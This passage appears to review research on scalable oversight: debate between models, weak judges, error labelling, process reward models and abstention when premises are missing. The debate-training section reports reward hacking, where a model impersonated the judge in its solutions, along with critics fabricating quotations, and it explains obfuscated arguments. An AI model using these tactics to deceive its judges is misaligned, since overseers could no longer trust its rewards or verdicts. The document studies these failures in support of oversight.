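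The two debate studies differ on whether confident judges are more accurate. When Carro and colleagues pooled people from two of their experiments, 61% were right after the debate, compared with 74% of those who reported at least 75 out of 100 confidence. In the detective debates, people who chose one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. Weighted voting depends on confident people being right more often, so its success in the first study may not carry over to debates in which a skilled debater exploits people's biases.

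### How well people agree on the kind of error

An overseer who correctly rejects an answer may still have to say what went wrong. In several studies, people sorted the errors in models' work into types, and researchers measured how often those people agreed.

The framework in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) distinguishes evidence that a model missed from evidence that it found but did not turn into the right answer. As part of that work, two people sorted 300 wrong answers into six types and chose the same type in 71% of cases (kappa 0.59). In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, a 2026 test of models on Vietnamese law, law students labelled 480 outputs with nine types of error, ranging from omissions to flawed reasoning, and reached a kappa of 0.72. Both kappas show agreement well beyond chance, but in Xia's study the diagnosis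 of a large minority of cases depended on who made it.

Percent agreement can overstate how well reviewers agree. For *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system that measures how AI agents perform on reasoning tasks, two people applied 17 error codes to records of the agents' work. They agreed 86.8% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.47, probably because most codes apply to few records. A language model agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.54.

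The instructions also matter. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how models handle altered versions of familiar puzzles, three people labelled the errors in individual reasoning steps. Each pair agreed on 89–93% of the labels, not corrected for chance. They were instructed to mark an error whenever they were unsure, which may have raised agreement by giving them the same default in doubtful cases. They also had a separate label for a step whose premise was a faulty conclusion from an earlier step. Without that label, one person might blame the later step's reasoning and another its premise.

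None of these sets of labels simply records whether the model's inputs were enough to settle the question. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) comes closest. In that paper, an AI agent diagnoses faults in large computer systems from logs and performance measurements. When the agent fails, a second model receives the correct diagnosis and looks for a chain of evidence that leads to it. If it finds one, the failure is labelled a "reasoning gap", and otherwise "data ambiguity". Two engineers also judged a sample of 30 items, and their agreement with the automatic labels was high (kappas of 0.70 and 0.92).

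However, the engineers also saw the correct diagnosis. Someone who knows which component failed may find the data convincing evidence for it, even when the data fits another component equally well. Gopal and Krishnan recognise this problem in their second model and treat its count of ambiguous cases as a minimum. Overseers usually don't have the correct answer, and none of these studies measures how well people can tell the two causes apart without it.

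## How debate supplies evidence and checks inference

Carro and colleagues found that people corrected some of their answers after reading a debate, but their experiment could not separate the effect of new facts from that of better reasoning. Other researchers have come closer to separating the two by controlling how much of the evidence the judge can see.

### From two claims to one checkable point

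Suppose two debaters disagree about whether the founder of Acme was born in France. A judge who knows nothing about Acme cannot choose between a bare "yes" and "no". The first debater therefore argues that Mira founded Acme, that she was born in Alder, and that Alder is in France. The opponent must then object to a specific part of this argument. If it replies that Alder is in Belgium, the dispute is about a fact, and the judge needs evidence, such as the passage that places Alder in France.

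The opponent could instead accept all three passages and object that none of them mentions both Acme and France. That dispute is about a step in the reasoning. The judge can settle it by reading the passages together, and another document would not help.

Longer arguments need more rounds. One debater divides its argument into parts, the opponent picks the part it disputes, and the first debater divides that part again. If each round halves what is in dispute, ten rounds reduce an argument of 1,024 steps to a single step. As Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) note in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the judge in Irving and colleagues' original protocol checks a single component, and that check decides the whole debate.

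The judge never examines the other 1,023 steps. It trusts them because an opponent that wanted to win chose not to attack them, which is reasonable only if the opponent can find a flaw and explain it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) states the condition as a requirement that lying be harder than refuting a lie. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope that both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which neither debater could do better by changing only its own strategy.

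Most experiments use a looser protocol, in which the debaters make speeches for a few rounds and the judge reads them all.

### When only the debaters can read the text

Early experiments mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, and the first results were poor. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) asked people who knew a text to write convincing arguments for a correct and an incorrect answer. The arguments did not help people who had not read the full text choose the correct answer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about equally well with and without the debate.

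Michael and colleagues had more success with skilled debaters. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to argue and judge questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions before deciding.

Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. For each speech, the model wrote 16 versions and a second model selected the most persuasive. The software again verified quotations, and the judges were either people or models. These were the accuracies in both studies:

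| Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 74% | 84% | – |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 80% | 78% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. They warn that these results depend on verified quotations. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and a judge who had never read the real one could not tell.

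### How much of the gain was evidence

The simplest explanation is that the judges lacked the text and the debates gave them the parts that mattered. The last row of the table fits this well. The full text raised the model judge's accuracy by 44.5 points, and debate raised it by about 28, or about 62% as much. GPT-4's failure as a debater in the earlier study also fits, since it quoted less than half as much new material per round as human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations.

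Judges did better after debates, even though human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% for human consultants. An opponent can bring up the passage that a dishonest speaker would leave out. Michael and colleagues suggest that the presence of an opponent also makes unchallenged claims more credible, so the judge needs fewer quotations to believe them.

The researchers labelled the causes of every wrong decision in the sessions with human debaters and consultants, sometimes giving one decision several labels. In 52% of the wrong decisions after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In another 20%, a consultant with the right answer had left out important evidence. After debates, the debater with the right answer had left out important evidence in 46% of the wrong decisions. The judge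 had missed a clear argument in 20% of the wrong decisions after consultancy and 38% after debate.

Debate judges look less attentive in these percentages because they made fewer errors overall. Failures to present or obtain evidence occurred in about 19% of all consultancy sessions and 7% of all debate sessions, while missed arguments occurred in 5–6% of both. Debate seems to have reduced evidence gaps without making judges much better at following arguments. However, each set of labels covers only about 25 wrong decisions.

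In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared tasks with and without hidden evidence, using Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters and four models of different strengths as judges. In three of the nine tasks, the debaters could quote an article that the judge could not see. Debate beat both consultancy and unaided answers for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But every judge did best when it received the article and no debate.

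The advantage over unaided answers mostly disappeared in tasks where the judge could see everything, including math, logic and general knowledge. In the text-only tasks of this kind, GPT-3.5 improved, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 got worse.

Debate still beat consultancy on these visible tasks, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also analysed the cases in which the stronger model argued for the answer it preferred. The opponent in debate made weak judges more sceptical. They were much more likely than in consultancy to notice when the preferred answer was wrong, but did slightly worse when it was right.

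Passing evidence to the judge thus explains much of debate's early success, but the tasks where the judge could see the text also differed in subject and difficulty from those where it was hidden. A better test would use the same questions throughout and include debates before a judge who already has the text. The main comparisons in these studies leave out that combination.

### When the judge can see the whole task

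Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate helps judges who can already see the complete problem and the proposed solution, so that hidden evidence could not explain any gain. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids.

One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A critic, the same model in another role, agrees or disagrees with it and gives reasons. Both then make further speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. This consultancy is a fairer comparison than the earlier ones because no model has to defend an answer it considers false.

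The researchers scored judges by *macro-F1*. For correct solutions, they calculate

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts correct solutions that the judge approves, $FP$ counts incorrect solutions that it approves, and $FN$ counts correct solutions that it rejects. They make the same calculation for incorrect solutions and average the two results. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 60% of the time but scores only 0.375.

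They also had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked the solution itself, for example by tracing the code. The results were:

| Debater and judge | Task | Score, consultancy | Score, debate | Gain in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14 | 99% | 98% |
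| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 14 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairs. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, because the judge then did better in consultancy. The improvement came mostly from judges rejecting more incorrect solutions. With the Gemini pair, for example, approvals of incorrect solutions fell from 18.3% of all verdicts to 8.3%.

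One programming task shows how a critic can help without supplying new evidence. The program had to build a rooted tree of $n$ points so that the sizes of all its subtrees added up to a given number $s$. The smallest possible total is $2n-1$, but the proposed program rejected only totals below $n$. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge made up a test with $n=3$ and $s=3$. The program accepted this input and built a tree whose total was 5 instead of 3. The judge could have found this error from the problem and the code alone, but it had not tried.

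Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. First, the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. Second, the judge must check what the critic says. Neither condition held in the two pairs that gained nothing. The critics were about as accurate as the unaided judges, and the judges checked less once a critic had spoken.

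In one gpt-oss case, a program gave the wrong answer for the input 0. The critic named that input, though it misreported what the program printed. The judge then wrongly claimed that the code contained a special rule for 0 and approved the program with a confidence of 0.99. The judge had the code, the problem and the right objection, so this was an inference error.

Five pairs are too few to show that both conditions are necessary, especially since both failed together. The judge's checking may also matter less than the table suggests. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They say the judges were probably rubber-stamping the critic much of the time. But critics tend to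 err on harder problems, which judges would also find harder, so the comparison exaggerates how far the critic misled them.

Results with a larger judge support the same conclusion. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the 35B model as judge of the same programming debates, the score after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the score after debate barely changed. The advantage of debate shrank from 14 points to about 3. The critic had mostly supplied an ability to assess solutions that the smaller judge lacked and the larger judge already had.

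A reader of the update objected that macro-F1 might favour debate because consultancy makes judges approve more often. Elasky and colleagues replied with ordinary accuracy figures, which also rose by 8 to 11 points for the three pairs that had gained. The update also added math problems, where debate beat consultancy for the larger Qwen pair and for gpt-oss. However, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after debate, 0.682 after consultancy and 0.750 when it saw only the solution, so debate avoided the harm done by a one-sided defence but did not improve on showing the judge the solution alone.

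Rebuttals made no measurable difference in the pairs that benefited. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94–99% of cases. This fits poorly with the idea that debate works by narrowing a dispute over many rounds. In these tasks, one objection usually contained everything the judge used. A single critique would also use fewer resources than a full debate. However, the result covers only the judging of finished solutions, not the training of debaters.

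### When the task itself leaves the answer open

Elasky and colleagues had to drop another set of programming tasks, BigCodeBench, from their main experiments because its tests often didn't match its instructions. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both the first and the last. January 1 to January 10 should therefore give ten days, but the automatic test expected nine. Both debaters' programs returned ten and the judge approved them, but the test marked them wrong.

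No debater can resolve such a gap by reasoning, because the instructions do not specify which answer the test will accept. Debate can make matters worse, because a critic can win by correctly predicting that a reasonable program will fail a faulty test, without finding a mistake in the program. An automatic review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, and ambiguous instructions were the most common problem. The researchers could use the debates to find these problems, since two well-argued but incompatible readings of a task are a sign that it needs rewriting.

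### A confirmed fact and a wrong verdict

Judges could check claims more reliably if they had access to a source, and a small experiment tested whether limited access helps. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about three fictional continents three times. The debaters had a page-long description of the continent. The judge did not, but it could ask another copy of the model whether the description supported a statement, and that copy could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

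The debater with the wrong answer won this share of the debates:

| Questions the judge could ask | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

A few checks made both judges worse. The experimenter then read the debates that each judge had decided correctly without checks and incorrectly with them. In about 60% of the 70B judge's cases, the checking model had rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment but did not mention a dispute, so the right reply was "not addressed". The checking model answered "no", which gave the judge false evidence.

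The 8B judge usually failed in a different way. In about 80% of its cases, it picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, was correctly told that the statement was true, and concluded that this debater was right. The added evidence was true, but the judge drew a bad inference from it. The judge in this experiment chose which statement to check, often badly, whereas in Irving and colleagues' protocol the opponent chooses which point the judge examines and has a reason to choose the one that matters.

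The 70B judge had little room to improve, since it made almost no errors without checks. There was also no test without a debate, so some correct answers may just have sounded more plausible. The 20-question test covered only 39 debates.

### Training the debaters

Debate's supporters want to use it to train models, and debaters may behave differently once winning earns them a reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a judge model's verdicts serve as the reward. *Reward hacking* occurs when the trained model learns to exploit the judge's errors, so its reward rises while its work stays the same or gets worse.

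The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward $r$, the share of eight judge votes that called its final answer correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned $1-r$. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

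In the baseline, the model learned to persuade the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed much closer to the truth and accuracy held near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The two-point gain is modest, but the lasting accuracy matters more because developers without the true answers would not know when to stop training.

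In one problem, the solver's answer required a cubic equation to have three positive solutions. The critic pointed out that the equation has only one at the solver's chosen value, and the judge correctly rejected the answer. Debate should encourage narrow objections like this one, which rests on no outside evidence.

The critic also learned less helpful habits in training. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded more for attacking them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. Besides pointing out skipped steps, it complained that problems were ambiguous, for instance about whether numbers had to be real. It was then claiming that the question itself lacked evidence, even when any ordinary reader would know what the question meant. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped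 this but left less room to explain a subtle error.

When the judge could not reason before answering and had to reply in under fifty words, the critic invented quotations from the solution. The judge could have checked them against the original but often did not. Allowing the solver a rebuttal made this weak judge more accurate and improved the solver's own accuracy. A rebuttal did not help with the standard judge. Rebuttals may therefore be worth including mainly when the judge can do little checking of its own.

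A solution could use standard undergraduate mathematics without proof, but the judge had to call it incorrect if it relied on a more advanced theorem, paper or competition solution without proving the cited result in full. The instructions included a warning that the solver might cite results that do not exist.

The rule makes the solver responsible for filling a gap in what the overseer can check. A judge with no search tool cannot tell a real theorem from an invented one, so it treats both as failures. This removes an easy way to fool the judge and encourages solvers to include the evidence it needs. But the judge must also reject a correct answer based on a real theorem, even though, under the same instructions, only the correctness of the final answer matters. "Not established" would be a more accurate verdict, but the judge had only two options. The judge followed the rule both with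 and without a critic, so comparing the two conditions doesn't show what the rule contributed.

Judging only the final answer creates another difficulty. After finding a flaw in a solution, the judge still has to work out whether the answer is correct anyway, and may have to solve the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of the benefit of narrowing a debate to one step.

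In a separate test, they rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the true verdict. The critic improved slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions well when they rewarded it for that directly. Knowing that a solution was wrong was evidently easier than convincing this judge, which fits the second condition proposed by Elasky and colleagues.

Others have had less success with debate training. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solvers became more accurate but critics increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. One important difference is that the other team's model could already solve most of its easier problems before training, which Kenton and colleagues think is why the team restricted how much the model could reason. Despite their own better results, Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the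 judge unless the rules restrain them.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Narrowing a dispute works only if someone can find the flaw. In an *obfuscated argument*, a dishonest debater divides a false claim into many plausible steps. At least one step is wrong, but neither debater knows which.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. The honest debater may have good reason to think the conclusion is false but still be unable to do better than challenge a step at random, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. The judge will almost certainly examine a sound step, assess it correctly and side with the dishonest debater. Better evidence about that step would not help, because the judge's error is assuming that an honest debater would have challenged the weakest step.

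An honest debater can doubt such an argument as a whole even if every step looks convincing. If each of the 1,000 steps is 99.9% likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are true is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, gives the honest debater a way to express that doubt. One debater, the prover, divides its claim into steps. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each step and does not have to name the false one. The prover then has to say where an estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it has no reliable way to show that a particular estimate is wrong. The estimator can therefore doubt many steps slightly and still reject the conclusion.

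Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The main assumption is stability, meaning that small changes in the estimates do not change the conclusion. The example above is unstable because raising each probability from 99.9% to 99.99% would raise the chance that the whole argument holds from 37% to 90%, and few judges could distinguish those two probabilities for a single step. An honest prover would have to find a more stable argument for the same claim, and some true claims may have no known argument of that kind.

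The experiments with short critiques do not settle whether this protocol would work in practice. Elasky and colleagues say the formal concern about obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to their debates, which have a different structure. Their tasks also had solutions that a program could check. Obfuscation is most worrying when an argument is too long for the judge to check and no program can check the solution.

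## What process supervision checks and what it assumes

Process supervision checks every step of the reasoning, usually with a process reward model, whereas debate relies on an opponent to find the faulty step. The meaning of the reward model's scores depends on how researchers labelled the steps it learned from.

### How steps get their labels

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, write a solution as a question $q$ followed by steps $s_1, \dots, s_T$. The solution up to step $t$ is called a *prefix*:

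$$\tau_{:t} = \langle q, s_1, \dots, s_t \rangle.$$

The label $y(\tau_{:t})$ is 1 if the prefix contains an error and 0 otherwise. Researchers label prefixes because a step that builds on a mistake is hard to judge on its own. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too, so the labels for a five-step solution might be 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. A process reward model estimates the probability that each prefix contains an error, and the first prefix it flags marks the first bad step.

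Developers use these scores to choose among several solutions or to reward a model during training. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes both uses in URSA, a system for math problems with pictures. When its reward model chose among 32 solutions, accuracy on one benchmark was 55.0%, compared with 50.7% for taking the most common answer. When the scores were used directly as training rewards, the model learned to write short, cautious solutions that scored well, and its accuracy fell below that of a model trained on final answers alone. URSA instead rewards correct answers and reduces the reward only when the score drops sharply partway through a solution.

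People can label steps by hand, but this is expensive. URSA's researchers labelled most of theirs automatically. From a given prefix, a model finishes the solution 16 times, and the researchers calculate

$$mc_t = \frac{\text{continuations that reach the correct answer}}{\text{all continuations}}.$$

One way to label steps is to have a model continue a partial solution several times. If any continuation succeeds, the method treats the steps so far as potentially correct. To find the first error, it tests the middle of the solution, then the middle of whichever half must contain the error, and so on. Jia and colleagues object that the resulting score reflects what happens after the step, not whether the step is right. For example, a bad step can get a good label if the model later notices the mistake and repairs it.

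Jia and colleagues use only the correctness of the final answer. They assume that a solution is correct if and only if every step is correct, and train a model whose combined error estimate for the whole solution is

$$\hat p = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j} e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the estimated probability of an error in prefix $t$, and a smaller $\alpha$ gives more weight to the prefixes with the highest $p_t$. Using only the highest $p_t$ failed because the model learned to evaluate only the last prefix, which contains the whole solution. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the weighted version scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error, compared with 38.1 for the next-best method that avoids human step labels. Models trained on human step labels still score higher.

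The assumption behind this method often fails. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), experienced graduate students checked solutions that two reasoning models wrote for 146 competition problems. The answers were correct in 80.1% of cases, but the reasoning was sound in only 39.7%. About half of the 117 correct answers rested on flawed reasoning, including all 13 for International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A method that learns from final answers would treat every step of those solutions as correct.

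### One label for both causes

Jia and colleagues count a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before, so inference errors and evidence gaps get the same label.

Consider a question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, and each sprint is 60 metres. How far does he run in a week? The answer is 540 metres. Suppose that three solutions all begin correctly, with $3 \times 3 = 9$ sprints a week, and then go wrong:

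| What the question gives as the length of a sprint | Second step | What is wrong with the step | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 metres | $9 \times 60 = 480$ metres | It is false and does not follow | Inference error |
| 50 metres, a misprint | $9 \times 50 = 450$ metres | It is false but follows | Evidence gap |
| Nothing | A sprint is 100 metres, so he runs 900 metres | It is false and does not follow | Joint failure |

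The labels are 0, 1 in every row, but each row needs a different fix. In the first row, the model needs to redo the multiplication. In the second, someone needs to correct the question. In the third, the model should have asked for the length.

Recording "false" and "does not follow" separately would identify the misprint. To distinguish the bad multiplication from the invented length, a labeller would also have to record whether the question contained the information the step needed.

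Guo and colleagues use a narrower rule, under which a step is correct if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. The solution with the misprint is correct by this rule. This judges the reasoning fairly, but someone has to check the question separately. Labels based on final answers do worse here. Since 450 is the wrong answer, they imply that one of the steps is faulty, so a reward model could learn to distrust a correct multiplication.

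These problems rarely arise in mathematics, because a math question normally states every premise and the solver can take them all as true. Any false step must then involve an inference error, since valid reasoning from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion. Labellers therefore have no reason to ask whether the solver had enough information.

Misreading a picture is still an inference error, because the evidence was available, but practice in algebra won't correct it. URSA created about 302,000 flawed solutions by having a model replace a condition in a correct solution with a similar but wrong one, as if it had misread the picture, and then continue from there. URSA labelled the altered step and all later ones as wrong, the same label it gave to errors of logic.

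### Removing a premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, tested what models do when a math question lacks something. Let $\mathcal{F}(P,Q)$ be the set of answers to question $Q$ that follow logically from the premises $P$. Removing a premise $P_i$ creates a *missing-premise problem* if

$$|\mathcal{F}(P,Q)| = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad |\mathcal{F}(P \setminus \{P_i\},Q)| \neq 1.$$

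In other words, the original question has exactly one answer and the shortened one does not.

The researchers built four sets of questions. The first has 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as $\ln(a+b)$. The second has 300 items that each combine the text of one elementary problem with the question from another. For the third, they deleted one number from each of 582 GSM8K questions and checked by hand that the result had no solution. For the fourth, they removed a necessary condition from each of 58 competition problems.

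The table gives results for the GSM8K questions. Length is the average number of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are the only models listed that were not built for extended reasoning:

| Model | Length, complete question | Length, premise missing | Abstained when premise missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
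| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| S1.1-32B | 1,896 | 5,024 | 16.0% |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a premise was missing, yet most of them, with the exception of OpenAI's o1, abstained less often than the ordinary models. Models handled obvious gaps better. When the question had nothing to do with the text, GPT-4o abstained in 96.3% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 84.3%. But when DeepSeek-R1 was asked for the value of $a$ with no other information, it reasoned for several minutes and answered 2.

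The reasoning models had often noticed the gap. In 95.5% of the GSM8K cases, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the question could be solved, on average by its second step. It then kept rereading the question and trying out assumptions, and usually gave an answer. It therefore failed to detect the gap less often than it failed to act on it. The 95.5% figure may overstate how well the model understood the gap, because it includes passing doubts and reasoning models express many doubts.

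*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. Models that did well on solvable questions abstained on only 18.6–41.4% of questions with missing information. The researchers then trained two open models with reinforcement learning that included such questions. Abstention by one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, rose from 21.1% to 63.6%. But it detected the missing information in 77.8% of cases, so in at least 14% of cases it detected the gap and still answered. When the researchers trained models to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, the models abstained in nearly 100% of the cases where they detected missing information.

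Training only on solvable questions can make a model worse at handling questions with missing premises. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 274 such questions. A model scores highest by asking for the missing premise, gets less credit for a formula that leaves the unknown quantity as a variable, and still less for abstaining. It loses points for inventing a value. Reinforcement learning on complete questions, with rewards only for correct answers, raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 83.7% to 93.9% but lowered its score on the missing-premise questions from 22.8 to 8.7. When about 30% of the training questions had a missing premise and the reward favoured asking, the missing-premise score rose to 51.7, and GSM8K accuracy was 91.5%.

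The comparison suggests that the decline comes from the training questions and rewards, and that developers can avoid most of it while losing only a little ordinary accuracy. The test used the same categories of behaviour as the training reward, which favours the new method. Both 2026 studies also predate the newest commercial models, so they are better evidence about the effects of training than about the best systems now available.

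### A filter against doubt

Some training data contains no objections to a question because developers removed them. URSA's training data began as 1.43 million problems with known answers, for which Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote or rewrote the solutions. One prompt told Gemini to trust the given answer and not to ask for more information. Another said that the conditions were sufficient, so Gemini must not ask for more. A final check rejected solutions that expressed doubt, with phrases such as "more conditions are needed" and "let us assume". About a million solutions remained.

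This filter was reasonable because the problems came with answers, and the researchers had noticed that Gemini wrote phrases such as "let me assume" when it could not solve a problem by itself. Rejecting those solutions also removes cases where a model invents a premise to reach the known answer. But if a problem lacked a measurement, the filter would also discard a solution that correctly pointed this out, and keep one that confidently ignored it.

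An example in one of the prompts shows how easily a premise can go unnoticed. Points A, B and C lie on a circle with centre O, angle AOB is 80°, and the task is to find angle ACB. The model solution halves 80° to get 40°. That is correct if C lies on the longer arc between A and B, but if C lies on the shorter arc, the angle is 140°. The text doesn't specify the arc. A picture could show which arc is meant, and the answer choices rule out the shorter one because they don't include 140°, but the model solution never states that C must be on the longer arc.

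A million solutions like this could teach a model that it always has enough information and that doubt is a sign of a bad answer. The URSA experiments do not test this, because their benchmarks measure accuracy on questions with known answers. A study by Fan and colleagues makes the effect plausible. After they trained a small Qwen model on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables, it wrote much longer answers to GSM8K questions and abstained less often when a premise was missing.

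A process reward model trained on such data could add to the problem. If the data contains only confident solutions, the model may give a low score to the step "the length of a sprint is not given", even though that step is true and follows from the question. Developers could check for this by including missing-premise questions in the reward model's training and test data. Some developers already reward abstention directly.

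### Checking steps against the evidence

A verifier that sees the evidence can do more than judge whether the steps fit together. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, built one for questions that require several passages. The answering model writes each step as two entities and a relation, such as (Alder, city in, France). The verifier checks the step against the passages before the model continues. It looks for four types of error, in this order:

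- procedural errors, where the steps go in circles or do not connect
- attribution errors, where an entity or relation does not appear in the passages
- logical errors, where the passages mention the entities but the step gives the wrong relation between them
- final-answer errors, where each step is valid but the reasoning does not reach the right answer

If SAFE finds an error, it explains the problem and suggests a correction. Five small and medium-sized models averaged 76.7% accuracy on 3,000 questions without a verifier and 85.6% with SAFE. Having the models check their own steps lowered accuracy slightly, to 75.2%. The suggestions helped more than the explanations. Llama 3.1 8B reached 85.4% with only suggestions and 77.9% with only explanations. In a smaller test, two stronger models gained about 3 points from the full system.

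Kwon and colleagues removed the 3–14% of questions for which they could find no complete chain of evidence, so the passages in these experiments always contained the necessary evidence. An attribution error therefore meant that the model had not followed adequate evidence. In normal use, the same error could mean that the search had missed a passage.

To examine that possibility separately, the researchers removed one necessary passage from each question, added "missing evidence" as a fifth type of error and trained the verifier to write a search query when it found one. Accuracy was 44.9% with the incomplete passages and 85.8% after the search. The latter is close to the accuracy with complete evidence, so the queries must usually have found what was missing. But every question in this test lacked a passage, so the results don't show whether the verifier would also report missing evidence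 when nothing was missing.

### What the agent had found by then

The evidence also changes over time when an agent alternates between searching and reasoning. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026) describes a system called GraphRail that accounts for this. GraphRail uses a language model to extract facts and claims from the question, the documents and the agent's reasoning, then compares them by fixed rules. When it audits a finished run, it checks each claim only against documents the agent had retrieved before making the claim, so that a document found later cannot justify an earlier guess.

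GraphRail assigns one of six states to each thing the question requires:

| State | What GraphRail finds | Closest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The reasoning contradicts a retrieved document | Inference error |
| Unsupported | The reasoning makes a claim that no retrieved document supports | Joint failure, unless the agent knew the fact from training |
| Unused | A document has the evidence but the reasoning does not address it | Inference error |
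| Missing | Neither the documents nor the reasoning cover the requirement | Evidence gap |
| Open | The reasoning addresses the requirement without claiming an answer | Evidence gap that the agent has left open |
| Grounded | The documents support the reasoning | None |

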